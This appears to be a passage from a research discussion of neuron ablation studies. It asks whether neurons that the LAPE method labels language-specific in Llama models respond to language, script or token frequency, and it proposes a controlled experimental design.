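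Much of the disagreement may come from what each test measures. Perplexity depends on the probability of every token in a text, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer the model ranks first. If ablation makes all four answers less likely by the same factor, perplexity rises but the multiple-choice score stays the same. Ablation may therefore do more damage when the model has to write in the language or return exact words. The results on XQuAD and the Japanese maths problems fit this explanation, although the French score on the same maths test fell by less than one point.

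Zeroing random neurons can do more harm than zeroing LAPE neurons because a typical neuron fires on some text in every language, so zeroing it disturbs every test. A LAPE neuron is inactive much of the time, and zeroing it then has little effect. Le and Li matched the random neurons to the LAPE neurons by number and module type, but not by how often they fire. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the Vietnamese questions also had little room to fall, since guessing would give 25%.

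The remaining conflict concerns Chinese neurons. Zeroing them lowered the grade for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 in Tang and colleagues' study, but raised it from 2.37 to 2.67 in Le and Li's. Tang and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter model and Le and Li used the 7-billion-parameter one, and the two studies used different versions of GPT-4 as the grader. Neither difference clearly explains why the grades moved in opposite directions.

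If an intervention raises perplexity but changes task scores little, the selected neurons could be tied to either language or token frequency. They might only make rare tokens more or less likely, or they might help the model spell Vietnamese words without helping it understand them.

### Ablating neurons that survive shuffling

Verma and colleagues also tested the neurons that LAPE selected on both the original text and a version with the words in each sentence shuffled. Since shuffling keeps the tokens, this group should include neurons that respond to frequency, as well as those that respond to script or particular words. For each language, they zeroed the group and divided the resulting perplexity on 100 examples by the original perplexity. They did the same for random sets of neurons of equal size.

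| Language | Llama 3.2 1B | Random control | Llama 3 8B | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2.79 | 1.06 | 4.35 | 1.02 |
| Chinese | 1.22 | 0.96 | 1.24 | 0.99 |
| French | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| English | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A ratio of 2.79 corresponds to a rise in loss of about 1.0, and a ratio of 1.12 to a rise of about 0.1. Neurons that LAPE selected only for the unshuffled text had much weaker effects, with a ratio of 1.08 for Hindi in the smaller model.

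The large effect for Hindi fits two explanations equally well. The neurons may respond to rare tokens, of which Hindi may have many, or they may recognise Devanagari, the script in which Hindi is written. After the ablation, the model sometimes mixed Devanagari and Latin letters within a word, which could suggest that the neurons recognise script. The rare-token explanation could also account for the mixing, because removing neurons that normally promote rare tokens would favour common ones, and the most common tokens are in Latin letters.

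In the published comparison, Verma and colleagues zeroed each language's neurons and tested the model on that language. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to zero the Hindi neurons and measure the loss on rare English, Tamil and Chinese tokens. They would also need stricter controls, because Verma and colleagues drew the random neurons from the whole model and matched them to the selected neurons only in number.

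For English in the smaller model, perplexity rose by an average of 272, with a ratio of 1.12, which implies an original perplexity of about 2,300. That is extraordinarily high for ordinary English sentences, so the exact ratios may depend on some unusual feature of the measurement. The large difference between Hindi and its control is probably still real.

### A test by language and frequency

None of these studies reports the loss by both language and token frequency. The following design would do so.

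The first step is to choose comparison languages whose tokens are as rare as the target language's. Each target language needs at least one, which requires counting token frequencies beforehand. Mondal and colleagues ran LAPE on English and nine Indian languages, and a similar set might work well. It should include English for its rare words.

The second step is to record the loss on every token before and after ablation, then average the change within each combination of language and frequency band, first by the frequency of the next token and then by the frequency of the token being read. The change in loss is a better measure than perplexity ratios, because averages of those ratios can depend heavily on a few difficult texts.

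**3. Replacement with averages from the same frequency band.** Zero can be a poor replacement for a neuron's activation. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, zeroing 188 English neurons raised the English loss by only 0.011, while replacing their activations with their averages from other languages raised it by 1.466. But an average over a whole language depends on token frequency as well as language. To hold frequency fixed, one can replace a neuron's activation on a rare Vietnamese token with its average on equally rare tokens in other languages. For a neuron that responds only to frequency, this average is the same as the Vietnamese one. A baseline ablation uses the Vietnamese average for that band and measures the harm from removing ordinary variation. Any additional harm from the first replacement must come from something other than frequency.

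**4. The random controls should be closely matched.** Each control neuron should be in the same layer as a selected neuron, fire about as often on the target language, and respond about as steeply to token frequency within a language. Matching on firing rate addresses the problem with Le and Li's comparison, and matching on frequency sensitivity addresses the confound. The study should report how many selected neurons have no close match, since some may not. Repeating the random draw perhaps 20 times would show how much the controls vary.

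**5. Subtracting the controls' effect in each language and band.** Rare tokens may be easier to disrupt whichever neurons are ablated. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that models copy rare tokens less reliably, even though the copying task is the same. Greater harm to rare tokens therefore isn't enough to identify a rare-token neuron.

**6. Researchers could divide the selected neurons and test the parts separately.** A natural division is between neurons that stay selective after frequency standardisation and those that don't. The parts should contain equal numbers of neurons for each language, as in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, because ablating a larger set usually does more damage. Researchers could also steer with each part, using prompts in a third language so that the prompt can't supply the answer.

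Intervening on the Vietnamese neurons that lose their selectivity after standardisation could show why LAPE selected them. If the intervention raises the loss on rare Indonesian and English tokens as much as on rare Vietnamese ones, and does so more than intervening on neurons matched on layer and firing rate alone, that would be direct evidence that LAPE selected them for their response to frequency. If the loss rises only on Vietnamese tokens, including common ones, the language label is justified. If it rises only on rare Vietnamese tokens, the neurons respond to both language and frequency.
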